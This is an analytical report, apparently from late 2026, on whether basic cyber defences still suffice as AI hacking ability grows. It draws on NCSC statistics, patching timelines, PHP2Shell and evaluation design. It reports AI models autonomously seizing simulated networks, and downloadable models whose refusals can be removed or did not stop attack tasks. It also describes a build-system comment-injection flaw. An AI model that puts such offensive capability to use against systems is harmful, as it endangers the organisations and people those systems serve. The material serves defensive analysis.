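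The number of incidents fell. The figures for the earlier year come from POST, Parliament's science and technology office. NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) confirms the later total.

| | 2025 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the NCSC handled | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |
| Nationally significant share | 48% | 24% |

The table shows that nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in the later year, even though AI hacking ability grew quickly during that year. If the NCSC counted incidents the same way in both years, this is some of the best evidence available for reading (c), that risk stays tolerable when basic defences are in place.

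There is reason to doubt that it did. On 22 April, according to Tabahriti (2026), Richard Horne said the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. The review year was then 33 weeks old, so at that rate the NCSC would already have handled about 130, well above the final total of 80. Horne may have been repeating the previous year's average, since that year's 204 incidents come to about four a week. The agency may also have changed how it classifies incidents.

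Another of Horne's figures is hard to reconcile with the table. Computer Weekly reports that between January and May 2026 the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure, such as hospitals, power and water, and its supporting organisations. If so, one part of the economy would account for 59% of the year's 337 incidents in just five months. That is possible, but the two totals may count different things. Until the NCSC explains the fall, it is weak evidence that defences improved or attackers did less.

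### From familiar attacks to sufficient defences

Incident records cannot show that an organisation with basic controls is safe enough, even if attackers with AI still use familiar methods and basic controls work against those methods. The main reason is that attackers usually take the easiest route that works.

Suppose criminals in the invented country, with its 300 protected and 700 unprotected firms, have time to attack 100 firms a year and can tell which ones are unprotected. They would attack only unprotected firms, so the records would contain no breach at a protected firm, whether the control could stop every attack or none. If AI let the same criminals attack 1,000 firms a year, they would run out of unprotected firms and attack the other 300, and only then would the records show how well the control worked.

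The first extra attacks that AI enables will probably hit small, weak targets. Meserole expects AI to have an especially large effect on thinly defended operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past. Strong defences might not face a serious test for some time, and until they do, attack records would seem to show that they work.

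States are a partial exception, because a spy agency wants access to a particular ministry or power company and can't switch to an easier victim. If state hackers regularly tried and failed to get into well-defended targets, that would be evidence that existing controls work. The NCSC's finding that state hackers often use unpatched flaws shows instead that many valuable targets have weak defences.

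Counts of reported attacks leave out those that nobody noticed. In the exercise that CISA described, specialists took full control of the organisation's domain without the defenders noticing, so the organisation would have reported nothing if they had been real spies. Constantin writes that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the review year, while its free warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise. Some of those signs were probably minor or false, but the gap suggests that many intrusions are never reported.

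AI developers such as OpenAI and Google can look for misuse in the records of their own services, but they cannot see what a criminal does with a downloaded model on a private computer. Meserole warns that attackers can also use openly released models that are distilled from more advanced ones but lack the original developer's safeguards. If attackers move to such models, developers may report less misuse even as total misuse grows.

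Records of attacks also lag behind AI capability. The NCSC's review year ended before either of the Astra models that broke into Zero Energy came out, and less than five months after AISI published its results for Mythos Preview. Martin reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, but this covers only the first few months of the change. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had already concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Both findings can be true if attackers are exploiting flaws sooner without yet exploiting many more of them.

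Finally, agencies often say that most victims lacked the basics. This supports (b), that organisations with the basics fare better, provided that victims lack them more often than other organisations do. It does not support (c). In the invented country, unprotected firms suffered 140 of the 143 breaches (98%) in the year before the new AI model and 420 of the 426 (99%) in the year after. An agency reading its incident files would find almost the same share of unprotected victims in both years, although total breaches had nearly tripled.

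A more useful statistic would be the share of firms with verified basic controls that suffer a breach each year. Insurers and the Cyber Essentials scheme are well placed to collect it. If that share stayed low after capable models became widely available, it would be direct evidence for (c), provided the threshold for "low" had been set beforehand.

The NCSC's wording is now fairly cautious. The summary of its *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) describes the fundamentals as still the best way to repel "many of the commodity attacks we see today", meaning the mass-produced attacks that criminals aim at everyone. The incident records support this claim well, but it doesn't cover skilled attackers or next year's attacks.

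### Grading the forecasts

An accurate forecast can avoid the lag in the records. The NCSC released its first public forecast on AI in January 2024, covering about two years. It expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving existing methods, and thought more sophisticated uses were unlikely before 2025. The second prediction was right. Google was still reporting productivity gains for attackers in January 2025, and Anthropic did not detect the espionage campaign it reported until that September. The first prediction is harder to assess because the NCSC did not say how it would measure volume.

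The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, uses the British intelligence community's standard terms for probability. Each term corresponds to a range of percentages.

| Forecast to 2027 | Probability | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI mostly improves existing techniques and does not create new ones | Highly likely (80–90%) | Correct for most reported attacks |
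| AI helps skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days | Highly likely (80–90%) | Google reported a first case in May 2026 |
| Threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain (95% or more) | Unclear, since the NCSC handled fewer incidents |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences do not change | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | Not measured |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely (25–35%) | AI models carried out such attacks in AISI's tests |

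The forecast about automation now looks the least accurate. The NCSC added that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". Eleven months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network without human help, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra did the same to Zero Energy. These were tests, and Zero Energy's router error arguably gave Astra a head start, but the forecast was about the *development* of automated attacks, which can happen in a laboratory before any criminal uses one.

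One such miss does not discredit the agency, because events with a 30% probability should happen about three times in ten, and the agency warned in the same document that "technical surprise is likely". The miss still matters to a board that planned on people remaining involved in attacks, since an attack that needs no skilled operator can hit many more targets at once.

The fourth forecast in the table is the most relevant to existing controls. The NCSC gave a 40–50% probability that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged or stayed the same. This does not contradict (c), because systems can become more vulnerable without becoming intolerably vulnerable. But a year after this forecast, agencies were telling organisations that the best defence remained unchanged.

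The NCSC's forecasts in 2026 were bleaker. In June, The Record reports, it judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI tools against known weaknesses in the ageing technology of critical infrastructure. In November, the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. According to Constantin, the NCSC judges in its annual review that AI-powered malware is highly likely to be used in a ransomware attack on such infrastructure by 2028, and that China, Russia and other states are equally likely to be "routinely" using AI hacking for political ends by then.

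The NCSC's June forecast counts against any claim that existing defences suffice for infrastructure, even though it concerns old flaws. Operators already know how to fix or isolate much of this equipment, but the NCSC expects that many will not have done so in time, which would leave those targets without working defences.

The ransomware forecast could come true without much change in the danger. If the 200 infrastructure incidents between January and May were typical, there would be about 960 in two years. Even if only one in 500 were a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, there would be an 85% chance of at least one such attack in that time. The forecast also includes no estimate of how many such attacks there would be or how bad they would be.

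The forecast about states may have largely come true already. Meserole told Congress in June that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents from reconnaissance through to data theft. The main uncertainty left in the forecast is whether states will do this "routinely" by 2028.

Infrastructure would still be at risk even if attackers could not use AI. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that the NCSC said could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

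### Complacency and the trend line

Martin reports the NCSC's view that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The agency adds that this advantage "is not a given" and will take investment. The government has committed £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. An earlier pilot, which used AI to search government networks, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. This spending is compatible with government agencies' advice that companies put existing defences first, but it suggests that the government does not expect those defences to be enough by themselves.

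On 16 November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) concluded that the government "appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". The committee was judging national resilience as a whole, including supplies of medicine and food, so headlines that presented its conclusion as a verdict on cyber security were overstated.

The committee did hear evidence on cyber security. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, described "extremely low levels of resilience" in government and the public sector. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, answered "no" when asked whether the government's plans were adequate to the threat. Their evidence suggests that much of the public sector lacks the basics that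 a well-run firm would have in place, but neither witness was assessing such a firm.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson promised to review the committee's report carefully and said that boosting resilience across government and society was "exactly what this government is doing". The spokesperson was responding to the charge of inaction, but did not address whether the action is enough, as McGuinness had. The peers also proposed a legal duty on companies and public services to run regular stress tests, which would produce better evidence about defences than either side had.

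*Government slammed for 'complacent' cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports a separate survey in which 51% of MPs thought the country was failing to keep pace with cyber risks. NCC Group, the company behind the survey, sells security services, and most MPs have no special knowledge of network defence. The result is better evidence of political concern than of actual risk.

Chris Meserole disputed another part of the public reaction, the idea that AI had made a sudden leap. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. He told Congress that the latest models followed a trend that had been visible for years. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93%.

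This is a good forecast, but it concerns fixing software, not breaking into networks. For hacking, Meserole relied on a series of discoveries. An AI agent found a flaw in a common database program in 2024, researchers found 15 zero-days with AI in spring 2025, and a Google system had found about 20 by that summer. These came from different teams using different methods, so they show progress but not how fast it is. AISI's estimate that capabilities were doubling faster than before is evidence against a steady trend. The Forum's members also benefit if Congress sees their products as predictable.

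Even if Meserole is right that progress is on trend, a model that improves as fast as expected can still overtake a defence that stays the same. If progress was predictable, anyone who declared existing controls sufficient in 2025 has less excuse for not retesting them, because they could have used the trend to work out roughly when to do so.

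## Patching when flaws are found faster

Every agency's list of basic controls includes installing security updates. That advice has hardly changed in twenty years, but how quickly a firm needs to patch depends on how soon attackers can use a newly published flaw. If attackers have become faster since 2020, a firm that still patches at its 2020 pace can be much less safe.

An update, or patch, repairs a flaw but also helps attackers find it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed. Attackers then try to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before users get round to installing the patch. The exposure window is the time a system spends open to attack:

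exposure window = time to patch − time to exploit

Both times run from the day the flaw becomes public, which is usually the day the patch comes out. A negative result means no exposure. Suppose a firm complies with Cyber Essentials by installing patches for serious flaws in 14 days, the scheme's long-standing limit. The firm is not exposed if attackers need 30 days to build a working exploit, but it is exposed for 12 days if they need only 2.

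Aspen Digital, part of the American think tank the Aspen Institute, reports that attackers now exploit flaws less than a day after publication on average. It also reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 days to 43. Together these figures suggest an exposure window of about 42 days.

That is only a rough guide. The average for attackers covers only flaws they exploited, and they ignore most flaws. An organisation that takes 43 days to fix its last machine may have fixed most of the others in the first week.

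Once attackers can write an exploit in a day, they have little to gain from writing it faster. Cutting that to an hour would add 23 hours to a window of 42 days. They gain more by finding flaws before a patch exists, as GPT-6 Astra did in a current database system during Irregular's tests. The time to exploit is then negative, which makes the window longer than the time to patch.

The number of flaws matters as well. Suppose ten serious flaws a year affect the firm, at random times, and each leaves it exposed for 12 days. The firm will have at least one open flaw 28% of the time. With 100 flaws a year, that rises to 96%. To get back to 28%, the firm would have to cut each exposure to about 29 hours.

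Finding more flaws does not always mean issuing proportionally more updates. In Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, Lionel Litty of the security company Menlo Security notes that Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws found by Mythos, compared with 22 found by an earlier Claude model. A browser maker can put hundreds of fixes into one automatic update.

### How defenders absorbed fuzzing

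Defenders have coped with a jump in automated bug-finding before. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watching for crashes, which often reveal security flaws. The technique dates from the late 1980s but became much more powerful around 2014 with a free tool called American Fuzzy Lop, which detected when an input reached a new part of a program and generated variations on it. Anyone with a spare computer, including criminals, could leave the tool running to find flaws.

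In the same year, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that a large share of the world's websites used. Fuzzing could have found it earlier. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source software. By August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects.

This worked largely because Google paid for the computers and made the results easy to use. The service's reports include the input that causes the crash, so developers can see at once that the problem is real. After a repair, the service reruns the input to check that the crash is gone. Developers could also fuzz new code before releasing it, whereas attackers usually had to wait for the release. The flaws also came to light over years, so most users had time to install the fixes.

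Defenders had some of the same advantages in 2026. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and software makers could scan their own code before anyone else saw it. But checking a model's report that some code looks dangerous takes more work than checking a crash, and the reports arrived within weeks.

### Project Glasswing and the queue for repairs

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. Companies used Mythos Preview to search their own software and found more than ten thousand flaws, hundreds of them serious. The project also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Aspen Digital reports how far those flaws had got by 22 May:

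| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real, with high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and 5% of those it had confirmed. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. Aspen Digital concludes that the constraints are now checking reports, writing fixes and getting users to install them, rather than finding flaws.

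The count came less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Researchers who disclose a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it, so the low number of patches in May was not yet a failure. Anthropic also did not publish the underlying data. Still, if maintainers had continued at the same pace, they would have needed about two and a half years to patch the remaining confirmed flaws.

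An unrepaired flaw does no harm while only defenders know about it, but attackers may soon find it too. AISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the frontier in June. If that gap holds, attackers could search the same public code with a comparable model long before maintainers have repaired all the flaws already found.

### The patch wave and a trial in government

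The NCSC had warned of this on 1 May, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to expect a "forced correction", with a rush of updates across all kinds of software as AI exposed flaws that had built up over decades.

Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC told organisations to start with internet-facing systems and work inwards, turn on automatic updates wherever suppliers offer them, and prepare to patch more often. If they can't patch everything at once, the NCSC said, they should patch internet-facing systems first and then critical security systems. It also told them to replace technology that no longer receives updates or bring it back within support.

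The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies met weekly to scan their own published code with frontier models. They produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. The teams saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, and the public bodies fixed all the critical ones.

One critical flaw affected a repository behind an important digital service. An outsider could make the government's build system run their code by posting a specially worded comment on a proposed code change. That could have exposed the system's access tokens, which the outsider could have used to tamper with the repository.

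The repair rate measures something different from Glasswing's, so the two can't be compared directly, although the government's looks far better. The government fixed all its *critical* weaknesses but doesn't report how many of the 407 findings were critical. Other defences already dealt with some of the findings. The £13,000 also excludes the cost of staff checking the models' work, which the government describes as essential.

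The trial was also an unusually easy case for patching. The bodies that found the flaws owned the code, had staff assigned to the work, and often ran the service themselves. A department that repairs its own website protects every visitor at once, while an open-source maintainer who repairs a library has to wait for thousands of users to install the new version.

### PHP2Shell

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, was a much harder test of patching in October 2026. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the non-profit PHP Foundation had learned of one of them from a security audit in 2024. Its developers could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking existing websites or required changes to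 many add-ons. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so the work kept stalling.

AI changed how dangerous the flaw was. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to develop a working exploit, which they reported on 11 August. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. When several defenders can find a flaw independently, an attacker probably can too. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

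The foundation took 71 days from Calif's report to release the patches. It gave them early to large web hosts and software distributors, on condition that everyone stayed silent until Thursday 22 October. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes how the secrecy broke down two days before that date. An anonymous post and a picture of the exploit tool circulated online, and Calif mistakenly published a video of an attack. The security firm Chainguard then released software containing the fix before the official patch was out. The foundation brought its release forward by a day.

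Leaks are hard to avoid when so many people need to know. If 50 organisations receive a patch early and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Telling fewer organisations would make a leak less likely but leave more websites unprotected on the day of release.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Many operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had been installed. These steps are part of a firm's time to patch, and a faster download doesn't shorten them.

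By the next day, the internet-scanning company Censys had counted about 1 million PHP services on a fixed version and 41 million on affected ones (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). The true share of repaired services was probably somewhat higher, since some distributors add a fix without changing the version number.

The attack many people feared had not come by 26 October. Researchers' decoy servers had received more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but the decoy had been set up to make the attack easy. Nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, and two security firms had withdrawn earlier claims.

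### What prevented a mass attack

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives some of the credit to distributing patches early, which protected the biggest hosts before most attackers knew what to look for. Whittaker also thinks "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit.

The difficulty of the exploit probably mattered more than patching. If about 40 million services were still unpatched the day after the release, and no large-scale attack on them succeeded in the following days, patching did not protect them. Incident responders told Greig that attackers were struggling with address space layout randomisation, an old operating system feature that puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory. As a result, an exploit that works on a researcher's machine tends to fail on someone else's server.

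Engineers had built that protection to make this kind of flaw harder to exploit, so one existing control still helped after another had fallen behind. Luck also played a part, because the flaws were of a kind the protection could hinder. But by 23 October the security company VulnCheck had found a way round it, and Trail of Bits soon had an unpublished exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary production servers. An attacker with similar skill could have done the same while most sites were still unpatched.

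In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Chuck Davis had already complained in Between The Hacks' *Black October* that defenders cannot decide what to do first when every flaw is an emergency. His criticism is fair for the month as a whole, but urgency was reasonable for PHP2Shell. Operators who shut their websites on 21 October could not know how long attackers would need, and a day offline is a small loss compared with losing control of a server.

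On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another PHP flaw that reopened the same attack path, even on systems with the October patch installed.

### Faster patching or a different process

The NCSC says organisations need familiar measures but have to take them sooner, as it repeated in its response to the Zero Energy result on 1 December. How much sooner depends on how quickly attackers exploit flaws. NCSC New Zealand has warned that frontier AI is collapsing exploit timelines "from days to hours", and patching can only keep pace if it also takes hours.

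Aspen Digital considers the whole process of finding, disclosing and patching flaws "fundamentally broken". It argues that defenders who take these steps one after another, over weeks or months, cannot keep up with AI agents that can take thousands of actions in succession. In July, for example, the security company Sysdig reported a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its own exploit in 31 seconds.

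The NCSC and Aspen Digital are partly talking about different delays. Before a user is safe, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw and write a patch, and then the user has to install it. The NCSC's advice to firms mostly shortens the installation delay. A firm that installed the PHP patch within an hour could do nothing about the 71 days before it, or about the time lost since 2024. Aspen Digital is right that telling firms to hurry does not remove those earlier delays.

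But "broken" is too strong, because the PHP Foundation still went through the usual steps and got the patch to the largest hosts before the public release by overlapping disclosure with installation. The worst delay came from an argument about how to repair the flaw. The foundation called the delay a "structural failure" (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*) and asked the companies that rely on PHP to pay for its security work. Whittaker notes that the number of bug reports is rising while the number of PHP contributors stays about the same.

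Aspen Digital wants the American government to give AI tools to operators of critical infrastructure, along with training and help in checking what the tools find. The training and help matter more than the tools. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's view that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. A team with 400 new reports and time to fix 20 may spend that time on the wrong ones, or stop installing ordinary updates.

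### Who can patch in hours

Large cloud companies and web hosts can probably patch in hours, because they know what software they run and can update many machines at once. A small firm that leaves its updates to a competent supplier can probably do the same, so size alone is a poor guide to how quickly an organisation patches. A bakery whose website updates itself overnight may be safer than a hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment.

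Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* cites a Reuters report that CISA was considering cutting the patching deadline for American federal agencies from an average of three weeks to three days. If attackers need one day to exploit a flaw, the longest permitted exposure would fall from 20 days to 2. Agencies would still have to meet the deadline, and the figures for CISA's catalogue suggest that repairs have been getting slower.

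Patching quickly has its own risks. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airports. Testing an update for a week before installing it would catch many such mistakes, but attackers could use the unpatched flaw in the meantime. Organisations can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later, if they have enough machines and staff.

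*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by CSIS, an American think tank, identifies small and medium-sized businesses, open-source projects and local utilities as especially vulnerable. It recommends that Congress pay for some of their repairs and that large technology companies help. Many of these organisations cannot afford to patch faster and lack the staff to patch within hours, even if instructed to.

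### What remains when there is no patch

Some systems will never receive a patch. The PHP Foundation repaired only versions from 8.2 onwards. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 were openly using an unsupported version. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get the fix. The exposure window for these systems has no end, so telling their owners to patch faster does not help.

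Whitehouse has made much the same point. The notes to Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* summarise his view that "patch faster" is not enough, and that organisations also need to expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better. NCSC New Zealand's guidance begins with listing what an organisation owns and which parts outsiders can reach, and gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment.

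Taking a system off the internet protects it from outsiders however quickly they can write an exploit. A water company can do this with a pump controller that only its engineers use. This protects less well against an intruder who is already in the company's office network, so the company also has to separate that network from the controller's and monitor the connection between them.

A council's public website has to stay reachable. If it runs on an unsupported version of PHP, the council can filter out known attacks and separate the site from systems that hold residents' records. A new attack may still get past the filter. The council would then lose the website but perhaps not the records. It would need a backup to restore the site, and it would still have to replace the old software to prevent the same attack from working again.

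## How to write a conclusion that can be refuted

The NI Cyber Security Centre, in *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, tells organisations that if they focus on strong fundamentals they can "stay resilient and ready for what comes next". Nobody could show that this advice was wrong, because it does not define "strong" or "resilient". If intruders took over the network of a firm that had followed it, the agency could reply that the firm's fundamentals can't have been strong, or that the firm was resilient because it recovered within a month.

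A conclusion without details is acceptable for general encouragement. But an agency that wants to claim that existing controls are enough, and to find out quickly if they stop being enough, has to specify the controls and how well organisations maintain them; the share of organisations that have them; the attacker's AI model, budget and skill; the harm and how much of it is acceptable; the result that would overturn the claim; and the date the claim lapses.

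### The advice rewritten

Here is the claim that the basics suffice, rewritten with those details. All the figures are invented.

> This claim covers the 30% of organisations that hold a current Cyber Essentials certificate. An attacker without hacking expertise, who starts from the public internet and attacks an organisation's computers but not its staff, will gain administrative control of the network in fewer than 5% of attempts. The attacker may use any model available on 1 January 2027, with its safeguards off, and spend up to $1,000 on it per attempt. Evaluators made 60 independent attempts, each on a different certified organisation, and none succeeded. The claim expires on 30 June 2027.

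| Term | What it excludes | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified organisations | Firms without a certificate | Sampled firms turn out to be better maintained than most certified firms |
| 30% of organisations | Any promise about the country as a whole | A survey finds that far fewer hold a certificate |
| Models available on 1 January | Later models and later versions | A model already available that day succeeds where the tested ones failed |
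| $1,000 and no expertise | States and professional gangs | A novice with better supporting software often succeeds within the budget |
| Administrative control, under 5% | Fraud, phishing and smaller thefts | Seven or more successes in 60 new trials |
| 30 June | Everything afterwards | None, because the claim has to be renewed or dropped |

A single success in 60 trials would not refute the claim, because a true success rate of 1%, well within the limit, would still produce at least one success 45% of the time. With one to six successes, the agency would have to withdraw the claim as unsupported, but could not call it false. Seven or more would refute it at the usual 5% level, because a true rate of 5% would produce that many only 3% of the time. The agency should publish these cut-offs before the trials. Otherwise it may be tempted to explain away the first two successes, since it can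 usually find something to blame, such as a misconfigured router.

Each trial needs a different target, because the 12 successes on Zero Energy were evidence about only one network. Evaluators also need to choose the firms at random and test them in their current state. The basic certificate lasts a year and relies on a firm's own answers to a questionnaire, so some holders will have fallen behind on updates. If the evaluators give two weeks' notice, many firms will catch up, and the trials will measure how well firms do when they expect an attack.

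After AISI's July incident, few boards would allow an AI agent without safeguards on their live systems. Evaluators could instead attack isolated copies of the networks. The copies would have no staff to deceive, so the hypothetical claim has to exclude phishing.

Evaluators also need to convert the limit per attempt into a limit per year, because a board cares about annual risk. A firm that faced four independent attempts in a year, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 19% chance of a takeover that year. If the board would accept no more than about 4%, the limit per attempt would have to be 1%, and the evaluators would need about 300 trials without a success.

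The budget is hard to specify because prices differ enormously between models. A limit of $1,000 is fairly generous, at about six times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes on Zero Energy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at one of its ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could afford about 840 such attempts with the DeepSeek model, although it is less capable than the other two.

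The agency therefore has to decide whether $1,000 pays for one long attack or hundreds of short ones, and let the evaluators spend all of it. AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models can productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluations typically allow, so a trial that stopped after $20 would provide little evidence of what an attacker with $1,000 could do.

Trials cannot cover everything real attackers do, so the conclusion could include a second trigger based on insurance records. For example, the agency could promise to withdraw its conclusion if more than 2% of certified firms made a cyber insurance claim in any three months. That figure would include attacks by experts and attacks that deceived staff. It would arrive later than the trial results, but it would reveal failures the trials could not find.

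### Choosing the lapse date

AISI's measurements of progress are the best available starting point for a lapse date. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

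Suppose that taking over a certified firm's network is a 30-hour task for an expert, and the best model can reliably complete 10-hour tasks. The defenders then have a threefold margin, and a steady trend would use it up after

months = doubling time × log₂(margin)

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over six months | How long a threefold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 1.7 times | 12.7 months |
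| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 2.4 times | 7.4 months |
| 3 months (invented) | 4 times | 4.8 months |

If an agency had made such a claim in November 2025, using the estimate of the time, the claim would have expired around December 2026. The estimate was revised three months later, which would have moved the expiry date to around the end of June 2026. An agency should therefore use the fastest credible estimate and recalculate whenever someone revises it.

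Other estimates support a doubling time of about four to six months. AISI reports that results from METR imply 4.2 months for software engineering tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research that found a doubling time for hacking of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024. In both hacking series, the more recent doubling time is shorter.

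None of these figures is reliable enough on its own to set a date. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The newest models it measured in May completed nearly all of its longest tasks, so AISI could not tell how much longer a task they could manage. In a later post, AISI reported that raising the token limit also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

Progress on a particular target can also be much more sudden than a trend in average task length would imply. If an agency had declared networks like Zero Energy safe in July because GPT-5.6 Sol could not break in, its claim would have held for about two months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

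Six months is therefore too long if the claim can expire only on a fixed date. In the invented example, the claim should also lapse two weeks after the release of any model that beats all the tested models on an agreed set of hacking tasks, unless evaluators have repeated the trials by then. The fixed date would still be useful, because attackers can improve their methods without a new model.

### When downloadable models catch up

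Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can no longer filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can train away the model's refusals. Existing controls then have to stop the model's attacks without the developer's help.

Defenders can thus prepare during the interval between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open-weight one. AISI found that this interval had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched models four months older on short tasks and a model nearly seven months older on simulated networks. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Working for the research group Epoch AI, Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a later model, GLM-5.3.

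If open-weight models also lag GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, one of similar ability will appear between January and April 2027, while the invented claim still applies. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the recent jumps in capability, so the lag could be longer. It could also be shorter for some kinds of attack, as it was for The Last Ones, AISI's older simulated company network.

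CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July, shortly before its developer planned to publish the weights. Kimi K3 took over the network in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. On average it was far behind, completing 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It failed to produce a full exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best models produced about 20. But an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one to succeed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

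Once attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards, the effect on a sufficiency claim depends on whether evaluators left the developer's safeguards on during the trials. If they did, the result no longer applies, and such a claim should expire no later than four months after the tested model's release. If the safeguards were off, as in the invented example, the success rate per attempt still applies, but many more people can now make attempts. A firm that used to face four attempts a year might face 20. If each has a 5% chance of success, the firm's yearly chance of a takeover would rise from 19% to 64%, even though its controls worked as well as before.

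### What developers' frameworks require

The leading developers already publish conditions under which they will add protections to a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February by the industry body that Meserole directs, lists the cyber thresholds its six member companies had in January. Four of the companies show the range:

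| Developer | Threshold, in brief | Outside defences it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | "Reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets, without human direction | "Hardened" |
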